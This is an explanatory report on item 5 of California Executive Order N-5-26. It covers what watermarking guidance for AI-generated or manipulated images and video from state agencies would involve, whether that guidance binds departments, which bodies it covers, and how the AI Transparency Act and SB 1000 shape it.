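# California's watermarking requirement for AI-generated images and video from state agencies

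## What does the order say, and what is a watermark?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-5-26, on artificial intelligence, on 30 March 2026. Most of it concerns how the state buys AI products and how state employees use them. The fifth and last item gives the California Department of Technology (CDT), which sets information technology policy for the state's executive branch, 120 days to issue guidance on how state departments should "appropriately watermark" what the order calls "AI-generated or significantly manipulated images or video". A watermark, in this loose sense, is a mark on a picture or in its file that people or their software can use to learn where the picture came from.

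### The text of item 5

Item 5 of the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* is one sentence of fewer than fifty words. It requires CDT to work with the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees CDT, to issue best practice guidance. The guidance is for departments and agencies, but the sentence doesn't specify whether they must follow it, and it doesn't mention private companies. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026), similarly wrote that the order as a whole directs state agencies and creates no immediate obligations for business.

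Item 5 says only "Within 120 days", without giving a start date, while items 1, 3 and 4 each run for 120 days from "the issuance of this Order". Newsom made the order effective immediately, so item 5's period most naturally starts at issuance too. If 31 March is day 1, day 120 is 28 July 2026. In *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), another law firm, Akin, likewise expected the agencies' recommendations by late July.

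CDT's guidance has to follow "industry best practices" and the requirements of sections 22757.2 and 22757.3 of the California Business and Professions Code. Both sections belong to the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a law on marking AI-made media. It applies to companies that make generative AI (GenAI), which is AI that produces new text, images, video or audio resembling the data it learned from. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, five days after CDT's deadline, so companies did not yet have to comply with the two sections when Newsom signed the order.

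Item 5 covers only images and video. It does not cover text, such as a letter or chatbot answer that GenAI drafted for a department, or stand-alone audio, such as a recorded telephone message in a synthetic voice. The omission of audio is a little odd, because both of the code sections cover audio alongside images and video. The order contains no explanation for the difference.

The order does not define the two terms its requirement most depends on, "watermark" and "significantly manipulated". Brightening a photograph of a reservoir presumably isn't significant manipulation, while using AI to fill an empty reservoir with water surely is. Plenty of ordinary work lies between those cases, such as removing a bystander or extending the sky to fit a web banner. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, the announcement from the California Governor's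 Office, shortens the phrase to "AI-generated images or manipulated video". The text of the order is a better guide, because the shortened version drops "significantly" and, read literally, leaves out AI-generated video.

### The rest of the order, and the reason for item 5

The other four items have little to do with pictures. Under item 1, CDT and the Department of General Services must recommend new certifications in which companies selling to the state would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Item 2 requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal decision to label a company a supply-chain risk, but sets no deadline. It arose from an ongoing dispute in which the Pentagon had given that label to the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass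 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge had temporarily blocked the label four days before Newsom signed the order. Item 3 calls for changes from GovOps that would keep the state from contracting with firms that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Under item 4, GovOps and its departments are to give employees access to vetted GenAI tools, expand their training, publish a toolkit for collecting less personal data, and build a pilot website that uses GenAI to organise state services around events such as a disaster or a new job. Item 4 is the most relevant to item 5, since giving more employees GenAI tools will probably lead to more AI-made pictures in state publications.

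Newsom did not specifically explain item 5. In his statement the day he issued the order, he said he wanted to ensure that "companies protect people's rights", and on X he described the order as a way to make AI companies working with the state protect privacy and civil liberties. Six months later, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the California Governor's Office summarized the March order as a measure on procurement, civil rights and "transparent, safe, and responsible AI adoption", and again did not mention watermarks.

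Any reason for the watermarking requirement has to be inferred from the recitals, the "whereas" clauses before the directives. In one, the Governor's Office listed the risks of GenAI as mass surveillance, "manipulation of information" and violations of civil rights and liberties. Items 1 to 3 clearly address surveillance and civil rights. Only item 5 directly addresses manipulation of information, so the reporter Aldgra Fredly wrote in *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) that its purpose was to avoid misinformation. Fredly's inference is fair, but the order doesn't state that purpose.

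Another recital supports a more modest purpose by giving the state a responsibility to see that GenAI tools "are deployed transparently". This purpose fits item 5 better, because the item deals with pictures that the state itself publishes. Residents could learn that a department had used a synthetic image. Item 5 does not cover a stranger who fakes a picture of a burning dam and adds a state seal.

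### Three things people call a watermark

California officials were using the word loosely well before the order. When Newsom signed the bill that became the AI Transparency Act, the California Governor's Office announced in the headline of *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) that the new laws would "require AI watermarking". The text underneath described disclosures "invisible to humans" that free tools could detect. The Act, as it stood when Newsom signed the order, does not contain the word. Its terms are "manifest" disclosure, a notice that people can easily perceive, and "latent" disclosure, a notice that is present but not readily perceived.

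Legislative staff and engineers use the word "watermark" more narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1000* (2026), its analysis of a bill to amend the Act, described watermarking as embedding a visible marker, such as a logo, or an invisible one in digital content. It discussed metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies a file, under a separate heading. The US standards agency, NIST, has a still stricter definition. Its *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) limits the word to information carried by the content itself, in its pixels or sounds, and excludes anything in a separate data field. A signed record attached to an image file is therefore a watermark in everyday political usage but not under NIST's definition. Because the order doesn't define the term, visible labels, invisible watermarks and attached records all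 need explaining.

Suppose a state department has no suitable photograph for a notice about storm closures, so it puts an AI-made image of a flooded road on its website.

The department could print a visible label, "AI-generated image", along the bottom edge of the picture. Viewers would need no software to learn that the picture is AI-generated, but the label wouldn't tell them which tool made it or when. If a resident posted a screenshot to a neighbourhood group, the label would still be there, because it is part of the displayed picture. Cropping the bottom strip would remove it, and NIST warns that people can easily edit out a mark that covers a small part of a picture, sometimes by accident. A label across the whole road would be harder to remove but would spoil the picture.

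An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to an image's pixels that are too slight for people to see but that matching software can detect. Someone who runs a website's picture of a flooded road through the right detector can learn that a particular company's tools produced it, but often little else, because some watermarks encode only their own presence. The detector will also sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermarking system, to the images its tools generate.

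Sources disagree about whether an invisible watermark survives a screenshot. The Assembly committee wrote in June 2026 that common screenshot tools can strip watermarks "relatively easily". A month later, a hoax image of Senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms through screenshots, and its SynthID signal was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Both accounts can be true because watermarking methods differ so much. NIST describes simple schemes that overwrite predictable pixels and that compression or cropping can destroy, as well as sturdier ones that spread the signal through the whole picture. The McConnell case shows that a good watermark can survive ordinary resharing, but not how often this happens. OpenAI writes only that watermarks "can be more durable" than metadata when someone takes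 a screenshot.

The remaining kind of mark is a record stored in the file with the picture. The best-developed version is Content Credentials, which follow an open technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). For the flooded road, the record could hold the name of the image generator, the time of creation and the later edits. A cryptographic signature lets software check who vouched for that information. The record can hold much more than a label or a pixel pattern normally does, but the visitor sees it only if the website or another program displays it. A screenshot loses the record because the resident's phone writes a new file containing only what was on the screen. Uploading, resizing or converting the picture can also remove it. Camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard for real photographs, so a person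 has to open the record and read it to see whether it lists an AI tool.

None of these marks shows whether the road is under water. OpenAI cautions that its signals do not guarantee that content is accurate or appears in the right context. An AI-made picture can accompany a true warning about a closed road. A missing signal proves little, since the picture may have come from a tool that adds none, or the signal may have been lost on the way. Marks can also make a real photograph of the flood look fake. The Assembly committee described how someone can feed such a photograph into a GenAI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark.

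Item 5 leaves CDT to choose among these marks, and the two standards it has to follow lead to different choices. Industry practice favours a combination. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials and adds SynthID to the same image, reasoning that the record carries the detail and the watermark remains if the record disappears. NIST suggests a similar pairing. Neither mark helps a person who simply looks at the website. When Newsom signed the order, the Act required companies to put a latent disclosure in AI-made images and also to offer users the option of a visible label, which such a person could see. The Legislature has since removed the visible option through SB 1000, which rewrote both of the code sections and became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), two months after CDT's deadline.

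## Has the guidance been issued, and does it bind state agencies?

The California Department of Technology's deadline for the guidance passed on 28 July 2026, but it is unclear whether the department met it. Two days later, none of the more than 200 pages listed on its website had a title that mentioned watermarking. The site's newest revision summaries for the state's two policy manuals dated from February 2026, before Newsom signed the order. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found neither the guidance nor any report of its release.

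CDT may still have issued the guidance. A list of page titles would not show a PDF, and CDT could have used the state's separate GenAI website or added the guidance to a manual after July. It could also have sent the guidance to departments without making it public. Item 4 of the order requires agencies to "publish" a toolkit on collecting less personal data, but item 5 requires CDT only to "issue" guidance "for departments and agencies", so a memo to their chief information officers would arguably be enough.

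Two official documents give weak hints about whether the guidance has been issued. In the September order from the California Governor's Office, Newsom listed the guidelines, reports and pilot projects that had followed his 2023 order on GenAI, but for the March order he described only what he had directed. He gave no results for any of its five items, so the omission isn't specific to watermarking. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* mentions procurement standards, vendor certifications and safeguards in its summary of the March order, but not watermarking. It also dates the order to 20 March, ten days too early, so it probably isn't a careful record.

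If CDT met the deadline, its guidance may already be out of date. SB 1000's changes to the AI Transparency Act took effect as soon as the bill became law in September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), and Item 5 does not require CDT to revise its guidance when the law changes. A department that received guidance in July could therefore be working from the old version of the Act. If CDT instead wrote its guidance in October or later, it could have taken the changes into account.

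### Do departments have to watermark anything?

Some early press reports described a firmer duty than the order contains. *California AI order requires firms seeking state contracts to have safeguards* (highplainsdem, 2026), a forum repost of a Reuters story, states that the order "requires agencies to watermark" images or videos that AI may have generated. The American Bazaar wrote that agencies "will have to watermark" them. Both reports added that agencies would do this in line with the state's guidance.

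The text from the California Governor's Office contains no direct command to departments. The only command in item 5, "shall issue", applies to CDT. The American Bazaar described the order more accurately later in the same article, where it wrote that the order directs the state to come up with best practices.

The press reading has some support, since Newsom probably would not have asked for guidance on how to "appropriately watermark" pictures if he expected departments to leave them unmarked. But he gave departments no deadline to start watermarking and no minimum standard to meet, and he did not ask them to report back. Elsewhere in the order he gave direct commands when he wanted to, as in item 4, which lists six tasks that GovOps and four named departments and offices "shall" carry out.

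The law firm Baker Botts, in *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, describes the order as "not enforceable in and of itself" and expects its binding effects to come from what agencies do next. The firm was thinking of companies, but the same reasoning applies to state departments. Whether they have to watermark depends on what CDT writes and which document it puts the text in.

Residents cannot enforce Newsom's order in court, because its closing clause states that it creates no enforceable rights or benefits against the state, its departments, its employees "or any other person". Someone who mistook an unmarked AI image on a state website for a photograph could not sue the department under the order, and no one could use it to sue CDT over a missed deadline. The clause looks routine, since the September order ends with the same words. It does not affect any duty a department has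 under a statute.

### How CDT's advice becomes a rule

The California Department of Technology (CDT) uses the word "guidance" for rules as well as advice, so the word alone doesn't settle whether the document is binding. In *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025), a notice to state technology officers, CDT wrote that it "has issued guidance through" two manuals and then called their contents "policies". CDT's *GenAI Guidelines* (2024) set out "required steps" for buying the technology. Government Technology, a trade publication, said those guidelines contain "mandates".

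One of the two manuals, the State Administrative Manual, sets policy for California state entities and covers GenAI in section 4986. The other, the Statewide Information Management Manual (SIMM), holds the forms, instructions and technical standards that departments use to comply. The California Department of Technology (CDT) can announce changes to either manual in a technology letter, a short official notice. For example, CDT's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) announced thirteen chapters on GenAI for the Administrative Manual, along with new and revised SIMM documents, all effective on 20 February 2025, the day CDT issued the letter.

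If CDT added a chapter on watermarking in the same way and wrote it with "must", departments within its scope would have to comply. A page of suggestions in the state's GenAI toolkit would carry much less weight. A technology letter can announce either kind of text, so a letter alone doesn't show that the guidance is mandatory. For example, Industry Insider's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates* describes a letter that made small edits to SIMM compliance documents and added language to the toolkit.

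Even a single chapter can mix rules with advice. In the final chapter, on training, of the State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* as it stood in February 2025, state bodies "must" have employees complete any mandatory GenAI course, but they only "should" consider a foundation course for all employees before deploying GenAI tools. CDT could write about watermarks the same way, for example by requiring some kind of mark but only recommending a particular technology.

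A department can also bind its own staff without waiting for CDT. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, part of the prison system's operations manual, requires a disclosure on AI-generated content that communicates directly with people about government services and benefits. The wording closely follows a disclosure rule already in the Administrative Manual. A department could write a similar rule now to require watermarks on its own images.

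Past practice suggests that a statewide rule may come well after the guidance. Newsom signed his first GenAI order on 6 September 2023, and the state released the resulting guidelines in March 2024. The Administrative Manual chapters followed eleven months later. At the same pace, a watermarking chapter would arrive around September 2027.

That comparison is rough. By February 2025, CDT also had to reflect three new AI statutes, which may have slowed the work or prompted much of it. CDT can also move faster. Its *Technology Letters* list shows that it issued a letter on GenAI purchasing and risk assessment on 21 March 2024, the same month as the guidelines.

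Small amendments to the GenAI chapters are also common. The California Department of General Services' *November 2025 Revision Summary* (2025) lists a clarification to the purchasing chapter, and its *February 2026 Revision Summary* (2026) lists one to the acceptable use chapter. Adding a paragraph about watermarks would not take much work. As of 30 July 2026, however, CDT's website listed no technology letter newer than the one from 20 February, which was about reporting security incidents.

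### What happens if a department ignores it?

If the guidance is only advice, a department that ignores it probably faces no formal consequences. The governor could press a department under his control to comply, and its head would have good reason to listen. CDT describes executive orders as "policy directives to state agencies", which suggests that it expects departments to take them seriously, but neither that description nor the governor's influence lets CDT penalize a department.

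A rule in the Administrative Manual would be stronger, but perhaps not by much. The 2025 text of section 4986 already requires disclosures on some AI-made content, but it sets no penalty for departments that omit them. Its main compliance check is SIMM 71B, a form in which a state body certifies that it complies with the state's technology policies. The chapter on buying GenAI requires this form. CDT could use it to ask whether a new image generator can mark its output, but it would be much less useful against an employee who later posts an unmarked picture made with a tool the department already owns.

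CDT announced a compliance and enforcement standard for information security in November 2024, but a missing label on an image is hardly a security breach. Unless CDT creates a separate process for checking published images, compliance will mostly depend on managers and communications staff.

### Which public bodies are covered?

Item 5 refers to "departments and agencies" without defining them. The Administrative Manual has two definitions that CDT could use, and the choice matters.

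An "Executive Branch State Entity" is a state department, agency, board or commission "under the direct authority of the Governor", such as the prison system or CDT. The broader term "State Entity" also covers bodies that the manual describes as outside the control of the executive branch. These include state colleges and universities, independently established bodies, and entities headed by constitutional officers such as the attorney general and the secretary of state. Californians elect these officers separately, so they do not work for the governor.

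Some chapters of the manual cover only "Executive Branch State Entities", while others cover every "State Entity". Four working chapters, on GenAI inventories, testing, acceptable use and staff training, cite Newsom's 2023 order as a basis and cover only Executive Branch State Entities. The chapters on training data, purchasing and privacy cite statutes instead of the order and cover every State Entity. CDT has not explained this pattern, and the chapters that cite neither the order nor a new AI law are split between the two terms. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a governor can direct the departments that report to him but needs the Legislature's help to direct officials who don't.

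Item 5 is an executive order, and no statute on watermarking by state agencies supports it. If CDT followed its earlier pattern, a rule based on item 5 alone would cover only the governor's own departments. Item 5 would then not prevent the secretary of state's office, which oversees California's elections, from publishing an unmarked AI-generated picture of a polling place. That is a problem if the purpose is to limit misinformation. The manual's existing disclosure rule is wider because it applies to all State Entities.

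CDT could also address its guidance to all state bodies and invite the independent ones to follow it voluntarily. This would be easy if the guidance were advisory, but harder if it were a binding rule. The University of California, for example, has considerable independence under the state constitution and might object to a binding instruction from a department that reports to the governor.

Neither definition mentions the Legislature, the courts, or local governments such as cities, counties and school districts. The governor cannot set communications policy for the Legislature or the courts by executive order because they are separate branches of government. Local governments could copy CDT's guidance, but item 5 does not require them to. The requirement therefore leaves out much of what residents think of as "the government". A storm closure notice, for example, is as likely to come from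 a county sheriff or a city as from a state department.

The manual's GenAI policy generally covers contractors and other authorised users who use GenAI within the state, as well as employees. If CDT put a watermarking rule in that policy, a department probably could not avoid it by hiring an outside design firm to make the image. If the guidance were only advisory, the department would have to put the requirement in the firm's contract to bind the firm.

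### The next governor

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. On 3 November, voters elected Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat and former state attorney general, to succeed him (Kuang, *It's official*, 2026). According to CBS News (2026), the race centred on the cost of living, housing, energy policy and relations with the federal government, so the campaign offers little indication of Becerra's views on watermarks.

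The March order has no expiry date, and a California governor's orders do not normally lapse when the governor leaves office. But Becerra can rescind or replace it without the Legislature's agreement. He could also leave it in place and ignore it, which may be the more likely way for an unfinished task to be dropped.

Item 5 calls for CDT to issue guidance only once. If CDT has done so by the time Becerra takes office, the order will have little further effect, and revoking it would not automatically withdraw the guidance. If CDT has not, Becerra will inherit an overdue assignment from the previous administration.

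Newsom's September order sets two deadlines in 2027, after his term ends, so he evidently expected some of his instructions to stay in force under his successor. Those deadlines are safer than item 5 because state law already requires GovOps to do the work, and would still require it if Becerra cancelled the order.

A rule in one of CDT's manuals or letters would probably last longer than the order itself. CDT's policies remain in place through changes of governor until CDT replaces or withdraws them. It has marked many older letters as superseded, but in June 2026 it still listed as "Active" its policies on open source software and social media from early 2010, two governors earlier, under Arnold Schwarzenegger. The label doesn't prove that anyone still applies a policy. CDT also lists as "Active" a 2011 letter about changing old references to "the California Technology Agency", a name the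 department no longer uses.

### Could the federal government override it?

Newsom issued the order during a dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) described "significant tension" between state and federal policy at the time. In December 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he asked his advisers to draft a federal bill that would override many of them.

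Trump also told his advisers that the bill should not preempt state laws on a state government's own procurement and use of AI. Item 5 falls well within that exception because it covers images and video that state departments make or publish. The exception doesn't apply to the task force, which could still sue over item 5. Such a lawsuit would be strange, though, because the item places no burden on any company.

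Congress might struggle to override such a policy. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors rather than giving orders to states. A federal law forbidding California to label its own images would look much like an order to a state.

The AI Transparency Act is more vulnerable to being overturned by Congress or a court because it regulates private companies. Item 5 depends on the Act because CDT's guidance has to follow it, and because departments will find watermarking much easier if the companies that supply their image generators have to build the marks in. If the companies' duties were removed, CDT could still recommend the same marks, but departments would have to find tools whose makers add them voluntarily, or require them when they buy.

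## What do the two code sections named in the order require?

Sections 22757.2 and 22757.3 of the Business and Professions Code require companies that make GenAI systems to mark the images, video and audio those systems produce, and to give the public a free way to read the marks. The sections place almost no requirements on people who only use such a system, as nearly every state department does. CDT therefore has to adapt rules written for developers into advice for departments that publish images. SB 1000 made this harder by rewriting both sections six months after Newsom signed the order.

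### The sections when Newsom signed the order

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), which began as SB 942, imposed duties on a "covered provider". In March 2026 that meant a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a GenAI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. The definition included the maker of a popular image generator but not a department that used the generator to illustrate a leaflet.

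Section 22757.2 required a covered provider to offer a free detection tool that let people check whether its own system had created or altered an image, video or recording. They could upload the file or paste a link, and other software could use the tool without going through the provider's website. The tool had to show any information it found about the system behind the content, but not information that could identify the user. The provider also had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked, and could not keep uploaded files longer than necessary. Each tool only had to recognise its own provider's output, so someone checking a picture of unknown origin might have to try several.

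Section 22757.3 required the provider to offer users a visible label, which the Act called a manifest disclosure, but users could decline it. The label had to identify the content as AI-generated and be clear, conspicuous, appropriate for the medium and understandable to a reasonable person.

Users had no such choice about the hidden mark, or latent disclosure. The provider had to include one in all images, video and audio that its system created. As far as was feasible and reasonable, the mark had to convey four pieces of information, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

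- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the GenAI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The hidden mark had to be readable by the provider's detection tool and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Both kinds of mark had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The Legislature set no test of durability, such as surviving a screenshot or a certain amount of compression.

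Under the old wording, the detection tool and the visible label covered content that a system "created or altered", but the hidden mark was compulsory only for content "created by" the system. A real photograph changed with GenAI arguably didn't need a hidden mark, even though one of the four data fields referred to the time of alteration. Item 5 was already broader than the old rule on hidden marks because it covers "significantly manipulated" pictures as well as generated ones.

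Section 22757.3 also covered licences, since many companies build products on someone else's model. A provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add hidden marks. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled that ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

The penalties are in section 22757.4, which item 5 does not cite. A violator owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, so a failure that lasted 30 days could cost $150,000. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue for the money.

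### What "in line with" could mean for a department

The order from the California Governor's Office requires the guidance to be "in line with the requirements outlined in" the two sections. As Akin noted, those requirements apply to large GenAI providers. A department cannot comply with most of them because it has no image generator of its own. But "in line with" is looser than "comply with", so CDT can adapt each duty for departments that use GenAI rather than provide it.

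The nearest equivalent to the detection tool is a check before publication. A communications officer could upload the finished picture to the free tool from the generator's maker and confirm that the mark is still there. CDT could also suggest that agencies put a link to the tool beside the picture so that residents can run the same check.

The rule on visible labels is harder to apply. The old text let the user choose whether to include one, and here the user is the department, so the Act would have allowed a department to decline the label. CDT could instead treat the Act's criteria for a good label as the standard for state pictures. That reading fits item 5 better, since the guidance is meant to help departments mark their pictures.

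The hidden mark requires less of a department, because the generator adds it and the department only has to leave it in place. Neither section forbids users to strip a mark, so advice against stripping would go beyond the Act, though it would serve the same purpose. The larger problem is that the mark doesn't identify who used the system. All four of its fields describe the content or the company's system. A resident who checked an AI-made picture of a flooded road could learn which company's tool produced it and when, but not that a state department had published it. If CDT wants the mark to show that a picture is official, it will have to ask for information that the Act doesn't require.

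The durability standard is also mainly the company's responsibility, since a department cannot make a generator's watermark stronger. But a department can easily destroy a watermark, so CDT could turn this duty into advice about editing and uploading files.

The licensing rules differ in that they can apply directly to a user. A department that licensed a company's model, ran it on state servers and adapted it could be a "third-party licensee". If its staff disabled the hidden marks, the company would have had to revoke the licence. An employee with an ordinary account on a commercial image generator cannot alter the system this way.

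Departments also can't assume that every tool they buy will add marks, because the Act covers only systems publicly accessible in California. A vendor that builds an image generator solely for state employees may not have to add marks under the Act, in which case the department would have to ask for them in its contract.

### What SB 1000 changed

Senator Josh Becker wrote the 2024 law, then wrote SB 1000 to fix problems with it before it took effect. SB 1000 passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1 but did not become law until 30 September, so the original sections were in force for about two months. A copy of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* that a legal website checked on 7 September still included the visible-label option.

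The table compares the March text with the enacted text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026).

| Subject | 30 March 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Makers of publicly accessible GenAI systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Makers of any publicly accessible GenAI system |
| Free tool | "AI detection tool" from the provider | "Disclosure verification tool" from the provider or a qualifying third party |
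| Alterations the tool may ignore | None | Minor modifications |
| Personal information in the tool's results | Never | Only with the person's express consent, after a warning |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it, user decides | Provider need not offer it |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Content the system created | Content the system created or altered, except by minor modification |
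| Information in the hidden mark | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| Durability | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with |
| Industry standards | Consistent with widely accepted standards | Compliant or interoperable with widely recognized standards |
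| Licensee that disables marks | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | Provider ends the licence or sends a notice within 72 hours; after a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | The same, but $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology |

The new rule on hidden marks closes the gap for altered pictures, so it matches item 5 better than the old one. But it is weaker in one respect, because the whole duty now applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The old text required a hidden mark in all cases and allowed for feasibility only in the mark's contents and durability.

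A "minor modification" is any of eight kinds of change: adjusting brightness, contrast or color; sharpening; saturating; resizing a file; scaling; cropping; converting a file's format; and removing noise, including background noise in audio. The Senate's privacy committee said in its April 2026 analysis of the bill that the aim was to keep small AI alterations from triggering the Act's duties. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, broadly agreed but wanted the editing techniques described more precisely. The list could help CDT decide which pictures are "significantly manipulated", since it is hard to call a change significant if it is too small to count under the Act.

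Becker removed the million-user threshold so that the Act would also cover people who download and modify open-source systems. He argued that implementing current provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model. That is probably true for a company that trains its own model, but less clear for a hobbyist who adapts a free one.

Becker's other main concern was compatibility. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, but only if the data follows widely adopted specifications. Becker warned that companies could comply with the 2024 law by using marks that the platforms would never read. He slightly overstated the problem when he said the law didn't require information consistent with widely adopted standards, since it already required the hidden mark to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards".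 But the old text didn't mention interoperability.

Disability Rights California prompted a late change by pointing out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking that speech as AI-generated could misrepresent their own words and reveal a disability. Becker was wary of an outright exemption because bad actors might exploit it. The final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, after which their marks must identify them as assistive technology. This matters little for item 5, since the group's concern was with audio.

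### The argument over the visible label

The loss of the visible-label option is the change that matters most to departments, because residents could see that label without any software. The Senate committee attributed the removal to concerns that such labels would be easy to spoof and could confuse people. Becker added that labels create a "binary signal", in which people assume a labelled picture is suspect and an unlabelled one is authentic, whether or not either assumption is justified.

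In a letter supporting the bill, the company ForensicVB wrote that offenders were reportedly labelling real child sexual abuse material as AI-generated in the hope that investigators would turn to other files first. The claim is second-hand, and the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes no figures to support it, but it shows how a false label could do harm. TechNet, a technology industry group, called the labelling requirements "unfeasible", according to the committee.

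CITED opposed removing the option. It argued that visible labels are the most accessible way for people to tell quickly where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading anyone. It also pointed to a Washington State bill, HB 1170, whose backers had copied California's approach, including visible labels.

CITED has the better argument about official pictures. Spoofing is mainly a problem when a picture comes from a stranger and nobody knows who added the label. On a department's own website, residents can reasonably assume the department added it. Becker's "binary signal" is still a risk there, because residents who see labels on some AI-made pictures may take the unlabelled ones for photographs. But that is a reason for a department to label its AI-made pictures consistently.

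SB 1000 does not forbid visible labels, but the Legislature declared in the bill that "conflicting" visible and hidden information damages trust. A department that adds its own label should therefore make sure it agrees with the hidden mark. For example, labeling a photograph "AI-generated" when its hidden record lists only an AI edit would create such a conflict.

### Does item 5 refer to the old text or the new?

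If CDT finished its guidance by the July deadline, it could only have followed the old text. It would also have known that changes were likely, because the version of SB 1000 that the Senate committee analyzed, dated 26 March, four days before Newsom signed the order, already removed the visible option. Guidance that CDT issues or revises after September is a harder case.

Justice Schauer's 1948 opinion for the California Supreme Court in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres, Inc.* set out the state's rule for laws that refer to other laws. The case concerned a theatre lease. State law let companies owned by Japanese nationals lease property to the extent allowed by "any treaty now existing" with Japan. The treaty ended in January 1940, and the parties signed a new lease that September. The landlord's successor argued that the lease was void because no treaty permitted it any longer. The court upheld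 the lease because state law had adopted the treaty's terms as they stood when the Legislature referred to them, and those terms still applied after the treaty ended.

Under the rule in *Palermo*, a statute that adopts specific provisions of another law adopts them as they read at that time, and later amendments don't apply unless lawmakers clearly intended them to. A general reference, such as one to the whole body of law on a subject, includes later changes. Item 5 cites two sections by number, which looks like a specific reference, so a simple reading of *Palermo* would tie the guidance to the text as it stood on 30 March.

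The court has since made clear that citing a statute by section number doesn't settle whether later amendments apply. *People v. Rojas* (Liu, 2023) concerned a ballot measure from 2000 that set harsher penalties for certain murders by members of a "criminal street gang", as defined in one numbered subdivision of the Penal Code. The Legislature narrowed that definition in 2021. The attorney general argued that the voters had permanently adopted the old definition, but the court applied the new one. Liu noted that other laws relied on the same definition and that the Legislature had amended it several times before the vote. Elsewhere in the measure, the voters had expressly tied references to statutes "as they existed on the effective date", so they could have done the same for the gang definition.

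Section 12 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code* (2014) points more directly to the new text. It provides that a reference to any portion of the code applies to all amendments "now or hereafter made". The Legislature enacted that wording in 1937, and it remains in a 2026 copy of the code. It isn't clear that section 12 applies to an executive order, because under section 8 these general provisions govern "the construction of this code", and an executive order is a separate document. If item 5 were part of the code, section 12 would settle the question.

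*Palermo* has a similar limit. Schauer called the rule a principle "of statutory law", and *Rojas* concerned a statute that voters passed. A court might well apply the same reasoning to a governor's order, but neither decision requires it to.

If intent decides the question, the case for applying the new text to any guidance written after September is stronger. Newsom did not tie the reference to a date. The Governor's Office announcement described the planned guidance as "consistent with state law", which most naturally means the law as it stands when CDT writes. He also cited sections that had not yet taken effect and that a pending bill would rewrite. In an earlier case that Liu discussed, the court doubted that lawmakers would have expected to amend one sentencing law every time they changed another. Newsom is similarly unlikely to have expected to reissue his order every time the Legislature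 amended the Act.

The best argument for using the old text is that item 5 was a single task, and only the old text existed at its deadline. That supports using it for guidance issued in July, but gives CDT little reason to base new guidance on rules that companies no longer have to follow.

A court is unlikely to decide the question because the order gives nobody a right to enforce it, so in practice the choice belongs to CDT. CDT can recommend visible labels under either version, since its guidance can be consistent with the Act and still go beyond the Act's requirements. The choice mainly affects how easily departments can label pictures. Under the old text, CDT could have told staff to switch on the visible label that every large provider had to offer. Now some generators may not have that option, and staff would have to add the label themselves in an editing program.

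### Could a department become a covered provider?

Before SB 1000, the million-user threshold would have kept most state tools outside the Act. Now even a small tool could be covered if it is publicly accessible. This matters in practice because item 4 of the order requires a pilot GenAI website.

CDT said that it "would not fall within the definition of covered provider" and expected only minor costs, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' May 2026 report on SB 1000. The bill had by then already dropped the user threshold. But CDT gave this view as part of a cost estimate, without recorded reasons, and spoke only for itself. Another department with a different tool could be covered.

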